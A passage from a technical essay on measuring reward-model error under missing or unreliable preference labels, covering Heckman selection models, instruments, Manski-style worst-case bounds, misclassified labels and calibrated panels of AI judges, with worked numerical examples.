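Heckman's two-step method is meant to correct this bias. The analyst first fits a probit model, which predicts from $w_i$ whether an answer gets a grade, and uses it to calculate $\lambda$ for each graded answer. The analyst then runs an ordinary linear regression of the grades on $x_i$ and $\lambda$. The coefficient on $\lambda$ estimates $\rho\sigma$, and the rest of the equation predicts the average grade without the selection bias.

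In the example so far, $\lambda$ is 1.16 for every answer, so the regression can't separate the bias from the true average. The developer needs something that changes how many answers get a grade without changing how good they are. Suppose evaluators get more time for a randomly chosen half of the answers, and they grade 60% of that half. There, $\lambda$ is 0.64 and the graded answers average 6.64. If $\mu$ is the true average and $b$ is $\rho\sigma$, then

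$$7.16 = \mu + 1.16\,b, \qquad 6.64 = \mu + 0.64\,b$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $b = 1$, so $\mu = 6$. The time limit is an instrument because it changes whether an answer gets a grade but not the grade it deserves.

### Why importance weighting fails

The usual correction for uneven labelling, importance weighting, weights each case by one divided by its chance of getting a label. In the group with a 30% chance, every graded answer gets the same weight, so the weighted average is still 7.16.

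Weighting can increase the bias. If the developer pools the two halves of the example, the graded answers average 6.82, while the true average is 6. Weighting each graded answer by the inverse of its true chance of getting a grade raises the estimate to 6.90, because this gives larger weights to the answers with short time limits, whose average was more inflated. Better estimates of the weights would not help, because these weights are already exact. No weights based on the record can correct for evaluators' choices among answers with identical records.

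### From grades to comparisons

A preference label has only two values, so a linear regression is the wrong second step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry model is a logit model, a standard economic model of choices between two options. A probit model is very similar but uses normal errors instead of logistic ones. If both equations have normal errors, the analyst can link the equations through a single correlation between their errors.

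The resulting method, probit with selection, dates from 1981. Stata's *heckprobit*, a page in the manual of a widely used statistics program, gives its formulas. To estimate reward-model error, let $Y_i$ again equal 1 if the reward model is wrong, which happens when $x_i\beta + \varepsilon_i > 0$. Both error terms now have a standard deviation of 1. Each comparison has one of three possible results, with these probabilities:

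| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Labelled, and the reward model is wrong | $\Phi_2(x_i\beta,\ w_i\gamma;\ \rho)$ |
| Labelled, and the reward model is right | $\Phi_2(-x_i\beta,\ w_i\gamma;\ -\rho)$ |
| No label | $\Phi(-w_i\gamma)$ |

$\Phi_2(h, k; \rho)$ is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$ fall below $h$ and $k$ respectively. The program searches for the values of $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\rho$ that make the observed results most likely. A developer could train a reward model the same way by replacing $x_i\beta$ with the reward gap and $Y_i$ with the evaluator's choice. For labels on a scale such as "slightly better" to "much better", Stata's *Bayesian sample selection models* lists an ordered version.

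Suppose a developer has 2,000 hard comparisons that at least some evaluators can judge. The reward model is wrong on 25% of them, and $\rho$ is −0.5, so comparisons that evaluators tend to label are ones the reward model tends to get right. The developer randomly assigns half of the comparisons a short time limit and half a long one. On average, the results would be:

| | Short limit | Long limit |
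|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Comparisons with a label | 300 | 600 |
| Reward-model errors found | 25 | 84 |
| Measured error | 8% | 14% |

The measured error rises when evaluators label more comparisons, which is already evidence of selection. The extra 300 labels include 59 errors, a rate of 20%. In every 1,000 comparisons, 400 would have no label under either limit. Probit with selection gives an estimated error rate of about 41% for the reward model on those 400, which brings the overall rate to the correct 25%. The developer has measured the error on the first 600, but the estimate for the last 400 depends on the normal distribution having the right shape.

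Calculating an inverse Mills ratio and adding it to a logit or probit model is a common mistake. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, found examples of this in a review of 25 articles in the journal *Criminology*. Heckman's two-step method was designed for a linear outcome equation and has no equally simple version for yes-or-no outcomes.

### Finding an instrument

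Statisticians call the requirement for an instrument the exclusion restriction, because the instrument appears in the selection equation but not in the outcome equation. A good instrument strongly affects whether a comparison gets a trustworthy label but doesn't affect the ideal label. If the outcome is reward-model error, the instrument must also be unrelated to whether the reward model is right.

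| Candidate instrument | How well it might work |
|---|---|
| Randomly assigned payment for judging a comparison | Good, if higher pay leads to more labels of the same accuracy |
| Randomly assigned time limit | Good only if the labels are equally accurate under both limits |
| The evaluator's general willingness to label | Good only if evaluators receive similar comparisons and are equally accurate |
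| How busy evaluators were that week | Doubtful, because busy weeks may bring harder comparisons |
| Length or recorded difficulty | Bad, because both can affect reward-model error directly |

Time limits are easy to randomise, but evaluators in a hurry may also miss more errors, so the measured error could differ between the two groups even without selection. The developer can reduce this problem by randomising how long evaluators have to decide whether to accept a comparison, then giving them the same generous time to judge each one they accept.

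Some evaluators answer "cannot judge" much more readily than others. An evaluator's willingness to judge would be a poor instrument if specialists received the hardest proofs, or if the most willing evaluators were the most likely to guess. Randomly assigning comparisons to evaluators solves the first problem but not the second.

HIV surveys provide the closest real-world test of this idea. Many people refuse a blood test, and people who suspect they have HIV may be more likely to refuse. Some interviewers are better than others at getting consent. In *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen (2018) studied a South African survey in which only 45% of women agreed to a test. Of the women who agreed, 27% had HIV. Filling in the missing results from recorded characteristics gave an estimate of 28%.

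Late in the survey, interviewers began giving people food vouchers whether or not they took the HIV test. Among women, 58% of those who received a voucher took the test, compared with 42% of the others. The infection rate among people tested was higher in the voucher group, which suggests that the people persuaded by the vouchers were more likely to have HIV. The standard selection model estimated that 33% of all women had HIV when the vouchers were the instrument, and 35% when the interviewer's identity was. The similar results are encouraging, but neither instrument was randomised, and the voucher estimate had a 95% interval of 23–42%.

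Results can also vary when researchers use the same survey and the same kind of instrument. Among men tested in a 2007 survey in Zambia, about 12% had HIV. Clark and Houle (2014), in *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models*, estimated the true prevalence at 20.1%, with an interval of 18.9–21.2%. McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues (2015), in *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates*, estimated it at 16.3%, with an interval of 11.0–18.4%, which does not overlap with the first.

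Clark and Houle also modelled the men whom interviewers never reached, while the 2015 study dealt with refusals and represented interviewers differently. According to the 2015 study, the usual intervals are too narrow because they ignore uncertainty in the fitted model, including in $\rho$. A developer who applied the standard method to reward-model error could therefore be much too confident in the result.

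### Applying the method

A developer with a plausible instrument could proceed as follows:

1. **Define selection.** Decide what counts as a trustworthy label. Keep every comparison that could have received one, including those that evaluators skipped or a filter removed.
2. **Find an instrument.** Choose it before seeing the results, and check that it has a large effect on how many comparisons get a label.
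3. **Fit the equations together.** Check that the program converges. An estimate of $\rho$ at −1 or 1 is a warning sign, because the model may then predict that the reward model is right, or wrong, on every unlabelled comparison.
4. **Test whether $\rho$ is zero.** If it is, the joint model will fit no better than two separate ones, apart from chance. A test that finds no evidence of selection may simply have too little data.
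5. **Report the result.** Give the measured and corrected errors, the interval for $\rho$, and the reason for believing that the instrument is valid. Repeat the analysis with a different error distribution.

The test in step 4 may reveal little. In a Stata example with data on 95 households, its p-value is 0.60, which gives no evidence of selection. But the estimate of $\rho$ is −0.70 with a 95% interval from −0.999 to 0.96, so the data are compatible with nearly any amount of selection.

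### Howe's experiments

In *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, Howe (2026) tested whether Heckman's method could improve the uncertainty estimates of neural networks. The simulated data had one input, $x$, between −3 and 3. The outcome was $\sin(1.5x) + 0.5x$ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Half of the 2,000 training points had a visible outcome, but the chance of seeing it fell from about 95% at one end of the range to 5% at the other. That chance also depended on a hidden factor, and Howe varied the factor's correlation with the noise from 0 to 0.9. In half of the settings, the chance depended on a random instrument as well.

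Howe trained ensembles of five networks and used the spread of their predictions and the estimated noise to form 90% intervals for new outcomes. The table shows how often these intervals contained the outcome in regions where at most 30% of training outcomes were visible. The correlation was 0.9, and the results are averages over eight runs.

| Method | Coverage with an instrument | Coverage without one |
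|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Importance weighting with the true probabilities | 43.1% | – |
| Heckman correction, two-step | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Heckman correction, both equations together | 89.1% | 84.7% |

The ordinary ensemble's intervals were too narrow because all five networks learned the same biased curve, so their predictions agreed. This problem disappeared when the hidden factor was unrelated to the noise, although outcomes were just as scarce in the same regions. Importance weighting increased the average bias from 0.44 without correction to 0.68 because, as in the grading example, it gave the most weight to the points whose noise was most strongly selected. With the two-step correction, the bias was 0.002.

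When the network kept the selection equation but $\rho$ was fixed at zero, it reached only 69.3% coverage, so most of the improvement came from letting the two error terms correlate, not from adding the equation.

Without an instrument, the two-step method had an average bias of 0.78, larger than the standard deviation of the noise. Fitting both equations together raised coverage to 84.7%, but the bias was still 0.58 and the estimate of $\rho$ fell to 0.14. The networks disagreed so much that their intervals were wide enough to contain most outcomes despite the bias. A developer who looked only at coverage would think the correction had mostly worked.

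Howe also found that a network that learned both equations at once from the start could absorb the selection bias into its predictions and push the estimate of $\rho$ towards zero. Fixing $\rho$ at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 passes through the data solved this. Reward models could have the same problem, since they are much more flexible than the linear equations economists use.

The method also helped with real data on California house prices and wine quality. Howe hid half of the outcomes using a known rule that included an instrument, then measured calibration error, which is the gap between the share of outcomes that intervals contain and the share they should contain. In the regions with few visible outcomes, the two-step correction had errors of 0.051 for houses and 0.138 for wine, compared with 0.201 and 0.223 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.235 and 0.252 for importance weighting.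 An ensemble trained on the complete data did best, with 0.026 and 0.049.

These experiments are good evidence against importance weighting when selection is hidden, but they were run under conditions that favoured Heckman's method. In the simulation, the errors were normal, as the method assumes, the instrument was strong and valid, and every part of the range had some visible outcomes. The outcomes were also numbers rather than preferences.

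Howe's last test used published AI benchmark results. Researchers choose which benchmarks to report, so a missing score may be lower than the reported ones. Howe modelled this choice using tables from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark scores, but had no instrument. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimate of $\rho$ went to −1 or 1. Some of the other estimates had opposite signs, with 0.87 for a pair of image benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation. Page limits at conferences and the release dates of datasets might serve as instruments, but until someone tests them, these fits provide no reliable correction.

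### What happens without an instrument

Heckman's equations can produce an estimate without an instrument because $\lambda$ is a curve while the rest of the regression is a straight line. But Mai and Wu (2023), in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*, point out that the curve is nearly straight over a wide range. As the share of cases with labels rises from 16% to 84%, $\lambda$ falls from 1.53 to 0.29, and a straight line can stay within 0.06 of it throughout. If the same features appear in both equations, the regression can barely distinguish the selection bias from the features' own effects, so a little noise can change the estimate a lot.

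Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, reviewed simulation studies of this problem. When $\lambda$ was closely related to the other features, the most robust of the simple methods was an ordinary regression on the selected cases, with no correction. That regression is biased, but it may be closer to the truth than a correction that varies widely from sample to sample. When the relationship was weaker, fitting both equations together was better than the two-step method.

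Researchers have often used the method without a convincing instrument. Bushway and colleagues found potentially valid instruments in only 4 of the 25 articles they reviewed. Only three articles clearly used the inverse Mills ratio, and many appeared to substitute a predicted probability. Software can prevent that mistake but can't supply an instrument. Mai and Wu propose choosing one automatically by searching for a set of features that predicts the observed outcomes well. But a good fit on labelled comparisons can't establish that a feature has no effect on the unlabelled ones.

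An instrument reduces but does not remove the result's dependence on the normal distribution. In the grading example, evaluators graded 30% or 60% of answers. A straight line through the two averages, extended to 100%, would give an estimated true average of 5.96, almost the same as Heckman's 6. But if evaluators graded only 5% or 15% of answers, the graded ones would average 8.06 and 7.55. The straight line would then give 3.2 while Heckman's formula would still give 6, even though both fit the two averages perfectly. The choice of curve therefore matters most when evaluators can label few of the hard cases.

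*Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation* calls the normality assumption a serious limitation because analysts can't easily test it. One alternative is to link the two error terms with a copula, a function that allows other patterns of dependence, such as a stronger link at one extreme than at the other. For women in the South African survey, the best-fitting copula raised the estimate from 33% to 39% with vouchers as the instrument, and from 35% to 37% with interviewers. A developer can use such comparisons to see how much the estimate depends on assuming normality, although agreement between two models doesn't prove either is correct.

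### Selection corrections for reward models

Machine-learning researchers have adapted Heckman's method. For example, *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* (Du, Wu and Tong, 2021) combines it with fairness constraints for problems such as predicting college achievement, which is observed only for students who attend. No published study seems to apply the method to a reward model trained on preferences.

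Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They train reward models on signals such as whether a user copied an answer. A user who does not copy it may dislike it, or may like it but have no reason to copy it. Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates the probability of each explanation, and they report more accurate reward models and better policies.

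ImplicitRM assumes that liking an answer and being inclined to act on it are independent given the recorded features. This corresponds to Heckman's model with $\rho$ set to zero. ImplicitRM also has to estimate two probabilities separately from data that show only their product. If users copy 12% of answers of some kind, they may like 40% and act on 30% of those, or like 20% and act on 60% of those. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimates of these probabilities are correct.

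Other corrections rely on recorded information too. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) mentions Heckman's model, but its approach is closer to weighting groups by their true size, with the groups formed from similarities in the text. This can work well if the text reveals why users left no feedback, but not if two similar answers differ in a hidden error that makes people less likely to rate one of them. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* models the chance that a pair gets a label as a function of the prompt alone, which also assumes there is no hidden selection.

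### Limits for hard comparisons

Heckman's model assumes that every observed label is correct. If a reward model is wrong on 8% of comparisons and the labels are wrong on 10%, with unrelated errors, the reward model's predictions will differ from about 16% of the labels. If the reward model and the labels share mistakes, the measured error can instead be far too low. Probit with selection would try to correct these figures for missing labels, but not for wrong ones.

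The developer must also know which comparisons went unlabelled and what their features were. Many public preference datasets contain only the comparisons that passed filtering. Someone who downloads such a dataset can't fit the selection equation, because every comparison in it has $R = 1$. The organisation that collected the data could avoid this by publishing the discarded comparisons with a record of why it removed them.

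Unsupported cases are a more fundamental problem, because no instrument can produce trustworthy labels for them. The developer can only assume that the pattern among supported cases also holds where there are no labels.

For reward model A in the running example, the developer knows that 80% of comparisons are supported and that the error on those is 8%. Probit with selection, with no other features, can match these two facts exactly for many different values of $\rho$:

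| Assumed correlation $\rho$ | Implied error on unsupported cases | Implied overall error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 13% |
| −0.8 | 62% | 19% |

Model A meets the developer's 15% limit under the first two assumptions but not under the third. All three assumptions fit the 8,000 labelled comparisons equally well, so the developer can't use that data to choose between them.

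## Worst-case bounds on reward-model error

A developer who can't justify one value of $\rho$ can report the results for all of them. Reward model A's overall error is 6.4% at $\rho = 1$, where it makes no errors on the unsupported cases, and 26.4% at $\rho = -1$, where it gets all of them wrong. Counting errors gives the same range without Heckman's equations. Model A made 640 errors on the 8,000 supported cases and could make anywhere from 0 to 2,000 on the other 2,000, so its total is between 640 and 2,640 out of 10,000.

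Economists call this approach partial identification, and Charles Manski has been developing it since 1989. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) recommends starting with the data and only the most credible assumptions, then reporting every value they allow, which together form the identified set. Researchers can then add stronger assumptions and show how much each one narrows the set.

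### The basic bound

One of Manski's first examples, which Molinari (2020) reviews in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, concerned people who were homeless when researchers first interviewed them. The researchers wanted to know what share had a home six months later, but could find only some of them again. Suppose they found 70% of the people and 60% of those had a home, which is 42% of the original group. The missing 30% might all have homes or all still be homeless, so the true share is between 42% and 72%.

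For reward models, let $Y = 1$ again mean that the reward model is wrong, and $R = 1$ that a comparison has a trustworthy label. The overall error is

$$P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 \mid R=1)\,P(R=1) + P(Y=1 \mid R=0)\,P(R=0)$$

The developer can measure everything on the right except $P(Y=1 \mid R=0)$, the error on unsupported cases. Replacing it with 0 and then with 1 gives

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=1)\,P(R=1) \;\le\; P(Y=1) \;\le\; P(Y=1 \mid R=1)\,P(R=1) + P(R=0)$$

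The two ends differ by $P(R=0)$, so the width of the range always equals the unsupported share, which is 20 percentage points here.

| | Lowest possible overall error | Highest possible overall error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 6.4% | 26.4% |
| Reward model B | 8.8% | 28.8% |

Both ranges include the developer's 15% limit, so neither model clearly passes or fails. The bound is sharp, meaning every value in the range is compatible with the data. Narrowing the range would require another assumption or more information.

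The bound still depends on the supported labels being correct. If evaluators also made mistakes on those, the lower end could be too high or the upper end too low. If 300 of the 2,000 unsupported cases had no ideal label, as in the earlier example, the upper end of A's range would fall to 23.4%.

The same reasoning works for ratings. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that for a rating from 1 to $M$, the average can lie anywhere in a range of width $M-1$ times the missing share. If 20% of ratings on a 1-to-5 star scale are missing, this range is 0.8 stars wide. When a quantity has no upper or lower limit, the missing values could be arbitrarily extreme, so the data put no limit on its average, but they can still limit its median. If 80% of the values are present, the median of all of them lies between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles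 of those present.

An instrument can narrow the bounds without assuming normally distributed error terms. In the earlier example with time limits, evaluators labelled 300 of 1,000 comparisons under the short limit (25 errors) and 600 of 1,000 under the long one (84 errors). The basic bounds are 2.5–72.5% for the first group and 8.4–48.4% for the second. The developer assigned the limits at random, so apart from chance both groups have the same true error rate, which must lie in both ranges. That leaves 8.4–48.4%, compared with about 5–60% if the developer pools the groups. Probit with selection gave a single figure of 25% from the same data, but only by assuming normally distributed error terms.

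The narrowest range isn't always the most useful. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose patients' survival rates are known only to lie within 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%. The third range sets the lower limit and the second sets the upper, although the first is the narrowest.

As before, an instrument can't help with the 2,000 unsupported cases in the running example, so A's range stays as wide as it was.

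### Using labels that are sometimes wrong

Suppose the developer asks ordinary evaluators to label the 2,000 unsupported cases anyway. Model A disagrees with 500 (25%) of their labels. The developer doesn't know which labels are wrong, but is confident that at most 600 (30%) are.

In a comparison between two responses, A is wrong if it disagrees with a correct label or agrees with a wrong one. In the worst case, all 500 disagreements are A's mistakes, and all 600 wrong labels are on comparisons where A agrees with the evaluators. A is then wrong on 1,100 unsupported cases, or 55%. In the best case, the evaluators are wrong in all 500 disagreements and right everywhere else, so A makes no errors. Its overall error is therefore between 6.4% and

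$$6.4\% + 0.2 \times 55\% = 17.4\%$$

These imperfect labels have lowered the upper end by 9 percentage points, but A still might not meet the 15% limit. If the developer could show that at most 18% of the labels were wrong, A's error on the unsupported cases would be at most 43%, and A would certainly meet the limit.

Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, derived the general formula. They published this work in the journal *Econometrica* in 1995 as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. If $Q$ is the observed frequency of an event and at most a share $\lambda$ of the observations are wrong, the true frequency $P$ satisfies

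$$Q - \lambda \;\le\; P \;\le\; Q + \lambda$$

where any limit below 0 or above 1 is replaced by 0 or 1. Here $Q$ is 25% and $\lambda$ is 30%, which gives 0–55%. Horowitz and Manski call data of this kind corrupted, because the errors can depend on the truth in any way.

They call data contaminated if errors occur independently of the truth. For example, a software fault might overwrite the labels on up to 30% of comparisons, chosen at random. The limits are then

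$$\frac{Q-\lambda}{1-\lambda} \;\le\; P \;\le\; \frac{Q}{1-\lambda}$$

The untouched 70% are a fair sample of all the comparisons. Even if every observed disagreement came from them, A would be wrong on only 25 of every 70, or about 36%.

Analysts often know something more specific about how labels go wrong, and Molinari (2008), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions with Misclassified Data*, developed a way to use this knowledge. The method treats the observed frequencies as the result of applying a table of misclassification probabilities to the true ones, then finds every true frequency compatible with what the analyst knows about the table. For model A, the table needs two numbers, the label error rate on comparisons that A gets wrong and the label error rate on those that A gets right.

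| Assumption about the labels on unsupported cases | A's error on those cases | A's overall error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 6.4–26.4% |
| At most 30% are wrong | 0–55% | 6.4–17.4% |
| At most 30% are wrong where A is wrong, and at most 30% where A is right | 0–36% | 6.4–13.5% |
| As above, and the two rates are equal | 0–25% | 6.4–11.4% |

The last two assumptions would let A pass, but they are risky. In the 55% case, the labels are wrong on 600 of A's 1,100 mistakes and on none of the comparisons that A gets right. This pattern is consistent with an average error rate of 30%, and it is plausible if A learned from similar evaluators and picked up their mistakes.

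The developer also needs a basis for the 30% figure. Horowitz and Manski quote an earlier textbook's suggestion that 1–10% of routine data are grossly wrong, but hard preference labels are probably wrong much more often. The developer could measure the evaluators' error rate on planted errors or on the hardest supported cases, then add a margin because the unsupported cases may be even harder. If the true rate exceeds the assumed limit, the bounds can be wrong.

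Noisy labels can also show that a reward model fails. If A disagreed with 60% of the labels on the unsupported cases, and at most 10% of those labels were wrong, A would be wrong on at least half of those cases. Its overall error would then be at least 16.4%, which is above the limit.

### Comparing two reward models

The developer may only need to know which reward model is better, but subtracting one error range from the other hardly helps. B's error could be 28.8% while A's is 6.4%, or B's could be 8.8% while A's is 26.4%, so A's advantage seems to lie anywhere between −17.6 and 22.4 percentage points.

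Most of these combinations are impossible. When A and B prefer the same response, they are either both right or both wrong, so the comparison can't affect the difference between them. Only the comparisons on which they disagree matter, and the developer can count those without any labels.

Suppose A and B disagree on 200 (10%) of the unsupported cases, and A made 240 fewer errors than B on the supported cases. A's overall lead shrinks to 40 errors if B is right in all 200 disagreements and grows to 440 if A is right in all of them.

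| Method | A's advantage over B |
|---|---|
| Subtract the separate ranges | −17.6 to 22.4 percentage points |
| Bound the difference directly | 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points |

Model A therefore makes fewer errors on these 10,000 comparisons whatever the missing labels are. This would hold as long as the models disagreed on less than 12% of the unsupported cases. If the ideal judge would accept either response, neither model is wrong, so disagreements of this kind can only narrow the range.

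In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) warns that bounding two quantities separately and subtracting the bounds generally gives a wider range for their difference than necessary. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for comparing human decisions with those of an algorithm. In medical testing, for example, researchers know whether a patient had the disease only if a doctor ordered a test. If the algorithm wouldn't have ordered one either, the unknown result affects the accuracy of both in the same way and cancels out of the comparison.

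Guerdan and colleagues prove that, for accuracy, the direct method narrows the range by at least twice the uncertainty about cases that neither the doctor nor the algorithm would test. The same effect appears with the reward models, which agree on 1,800 unsupported cases, or 18% of the total, and the direct method narrows the range by 36 percentage points. The researchers found no improvement for another measure, the share of selected cases that really are positive.

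The comparison shows that the developer should prefer reward model A to B, but A's overall error could still be 26.4%, which might be too high.

### Sampling error

An identified set is the range of values that would remain possible even with an infinitely large sample of the same kind. A confidence interval is also a range, but it allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A developer estimating error on future comparisons has to allow for both kinds of uncertainty.

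The next table shows how the number of supported labels affects A's range, assuming the measured error stays at 8% and exactly 20% of future comparisons are unsupported.

| Supported cases with labels | Estimated identified set | Range including 95% sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.4–26.4% | 3.4–29.4% |
| 8,000 | 6.4–26.4% | 5.9–26.9% |
| 800,000 | 6.4–26.4% | 6.4–26.4% |

Labelling 100 times as many comparisons would remove about one percentage point of uncertainty and leave the other 20 points. As Molinari notes, only a different and better type of data, such as data with fewer missing values, can solve an identification problem.

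Econometricians also distinguish between a confidence interval for the whole identified set and one for the true value. The interval for the true value can be slightly narrower because the true error can't be close to both 6.4% and 26.4%, so the interval needs to allow for sampling error at only one end. With 200 labels, a 95% interval for the true error would be 3.9–28.9%.

Neither kind of range implies that values near the middle are more likely. The midpoint of A's identified set is 16.4%, but the data provide no more support for that figure than for 7% or 26%.

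Sampling error matters more for the comparison with B, because the lower end of A's advantage is only 0.4 percentage points. If A and B also disagree on 10% of supported cases, the sampling error is about 0.6 points either way, so A's advantage on future comparisons could be anywhere from −0.2 to 5.0 points. If the developer collected four times as many comparisons and the error rates stayed the same, the range would be 0.1 to 4.7 points, and A would again be better across the whole range.

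### Panels of AI judges

A developer can't avoid worst-case bounds by having many AI judges label the unsupported cases without outside information about how accurate the judges are. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) proved in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without this information, the share of cases for which the true answer is "yes" could be anything from 0 to 100%, no matter how many judges there are or how often each one answers.

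The proof is short. Let $\theta$ be the true share of "yes" cases. Let $q_1(u)$ be the probability that the panel gives the pattern of verdicts $u$ when the answer is "yes", and $q_0(u)$ the probability when it is "no". The developer observes only the overall frequency of each pattern:

$$p(u) = \theta\,q_1(u) + (1-\theta)\,q_0(u)$$

If the verdicts are independent of the truth, then $q_1$ and $q_0$ both equal $p$, and the equation holds for every value of $\theta$. For example, suppose three judges unanimously accept 80% of a set of proofs and unanimously reject the rest. We would see the same verdicts if the judges were perfect and 80% of the proofs were correct, or if all three accepted fluent proofs, fluency was unrelated to correctness, and only 30% were correct.

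The Dawid–Skene model avoids this problem by assuming that judges make independent errors. Chen and colleagues reject that assumption for AI judges, which share training data and methods. They also show that it doesn't help to assume that correct proofs get at least as many "yes" verdicts as incorrect ones, because the numbers could still be equal. Without assumptions that rule out uninformative judges, any statistical method that always produces a valid 95% confidence interval must return the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

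Calibration can narrow the range. Suppose the developer knows that a judge says "yes" in at least a share $a$ of true "yes" cases, its minimum sensitivity, and says "no" in at least a share $b$ of true "no" cases, its minimum specificity. If the judge says "yes" in a share $w$ of all cases, then

$$\frac{w+b-1}{b} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{w}{a}$$

with the limits again kept between 0 and 1. For the upper limit, true "yes" cases alone produce "yes" verdicts in at least a share $a\theta$ of all cases, and this can't exceed $w$. For the lower limit, true "no" cases can produce "yes" verdicts in at most a share $(1-b)(1-\theta)$ of all cases, so true "yes" cases must account for the rest.

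This can also bound A's error. A judge's disagreement with A counts as "yes, A is wrong". Suppose the judge disagrees with A in 25% of unsupported cases. If it catches at least 70% of A's mistakes and agrees with A in at least 90% of the cases A gets right, then A is wrong in between $0.15/0.9 = 17\%$ and $0.25/0.7 = 36\%$ of unsupported cases. A's overall error is then between 9.7% and 13.5%, so A passes.

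The first figure is the hard one to justify, because a judge that catches 70% of another reward model's mistakes may catch a far smaller share of A's, especially if it learned from the same data as A.

Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on 1,000 responses that three older AI models had labelled as toxic or not. Experts determined the true labels, and 65% of the responses were toxic. GPT-4 labelled 56.2% of the responses as toxic. It correctly labelled 79.5% of the toxic responses and 87.1% of the non-toxic ones.

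| Information used | Bounds on the toxic share |
|---|---|
| Verdicts only, with no calibration | 0–100% |
| Claude-2, calibrated | 15.6–78.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, calibrated | 39.1–73.0% |
| GPT-4, calibrated | 49.7–70.7% |
| All three, calibrated separately | 49.7–70.7% |
| All three, allowing for sampling error in the calibration | 46.8–74.4% |
| Number of "toxic" votes and average calibration | 34.8–73.1% |

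Adding the two weaker judges to GPT-4 did not change the range, even with the frequency of every combination of verdicts. Storing only the number of votes for each response nearly doubled the width of the range, because two votes from better judges then looked the same as two from worse ones. The data for a larger set of 28,194 responses contained only vote counts, and the calibrated range was 55.4–100%, which has no useful upper limit.

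Unanimity was an imperfect guide too. All three judges missed 14.2% of the toxic responses, and all three flagged 4.3% of the non-toxic ones.

This example shows how the method works but not that it saves human work, because experts had already labelled all 1,000 responses. The formula Choi and colleagues used to correct a judge's verdicts gives exactly 65% with GPT-4's measured rates. Chen and colleagues get a range because they treat those rates as minimums. The bounds still hold if GPT-4 does better on new responses, but they might exclude the true share if it does worse.

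The bounds can sometimes reveal a bad calibration. If another judge flagged 90% of the responses and, according to its calibration, cleared at least 90% of the non-toxic ones, then at least 89% of the responses would have to be toxic. That contradicts GPT-4's upper limit of 70.7%, so at least one of the two calibrations must be wrong. Judges with consistent ranges may still share the same mistake.

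Asking one judge the same question several times can also help, if the developer has calibrated its average answer. In a simulation where the judge answered five times per case, the average alone limited the true share of "yes" cases to 38.3–81.2%. Using the number of "yes" answers for each case narrowed this to 47.9–78.4%. The counts ruled out 81.2% because only 11.8% of the simulated cases had no "yes" answers. A true share of 81.2% would require every "yes" answer to come from a true "yes" case, leaving the other 18.8% of cases with none.

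If experts can label a representative sample, the developer may prefer a single estimate. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) combine a few human labels with many verdicts from an AI judge. They use the human labels to set plausible ranges for the judge's error rates, then find the failure rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. This adds some bias but reduces random variation. A version that groups cases by the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tested. But the method needs human labels from the same kind of cases as the AI verdicts, and unsupported cases have no human labels.

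### When the bounds are too wide

In 1954, long before Manski, William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested an approach similar to worst-case bounds for survey non-response, but Cochran later concluded that the resulting values were too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly criticizes worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect because they often include zero, so a researcher can't tell whether the treatment helps or harms.

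This objection is correct for the developer's main question. With 20% of cases unsupported, the upper end of the range is at least 20% for any reward model, even one that makes no errors on supported cases. The basic bound therefore can't show that a model meets a 15% limit, or any other limit below the unsupported share.

The same bound can determine whether a model passes when fewer cases are unsupported. If only 5% were unsupported and A's error on the rest were still 8%, its overall error would be between 7.6% and 12.6%, and it would pass. A would pass as long as the unsupported share stayed below about 7.6%. For B, whose measured error is 11%, the cutoff is about 4.5%.

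The bound can also rule out a reward model even when many cases are unsupported. A model with 20% error on the supported cases would have an overall error between 16% and 36%, so it would fail the 15% limit even if it made no errors on the unsupported cases. The choice between A and B shows that two models can be clearly compared even when the range for each is wide.

When the range is too wide to settle a question, the developer can assume a limit on how much worse the reward model is on unsupported cases, or find a way to get trustworthy labels for some of them. Manski argues for reporting the wide range first because stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. A developer who reports A's overall error as 8% has assumed that A is no worse on long proofs than on short factual questions. If that assumption is wrong, the true error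 could be as high as 26.4%.

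## Sensitivity analysis between the optimistic and the worst case

Reward model A's overall error probably lies between the optimistic figure of 8% and the worst case of 26.4%. A sensitivity analysis shows what the developer could conclude at each point in that range.

The developer first chooses a sensitivity parameter, a number that states how far unsupported cases may differ from supported ones. A simple choice is the ratio between the two error rates. If A's error on unsupported cases is at most $\Gamma$ times its 8% error on supported cases, then

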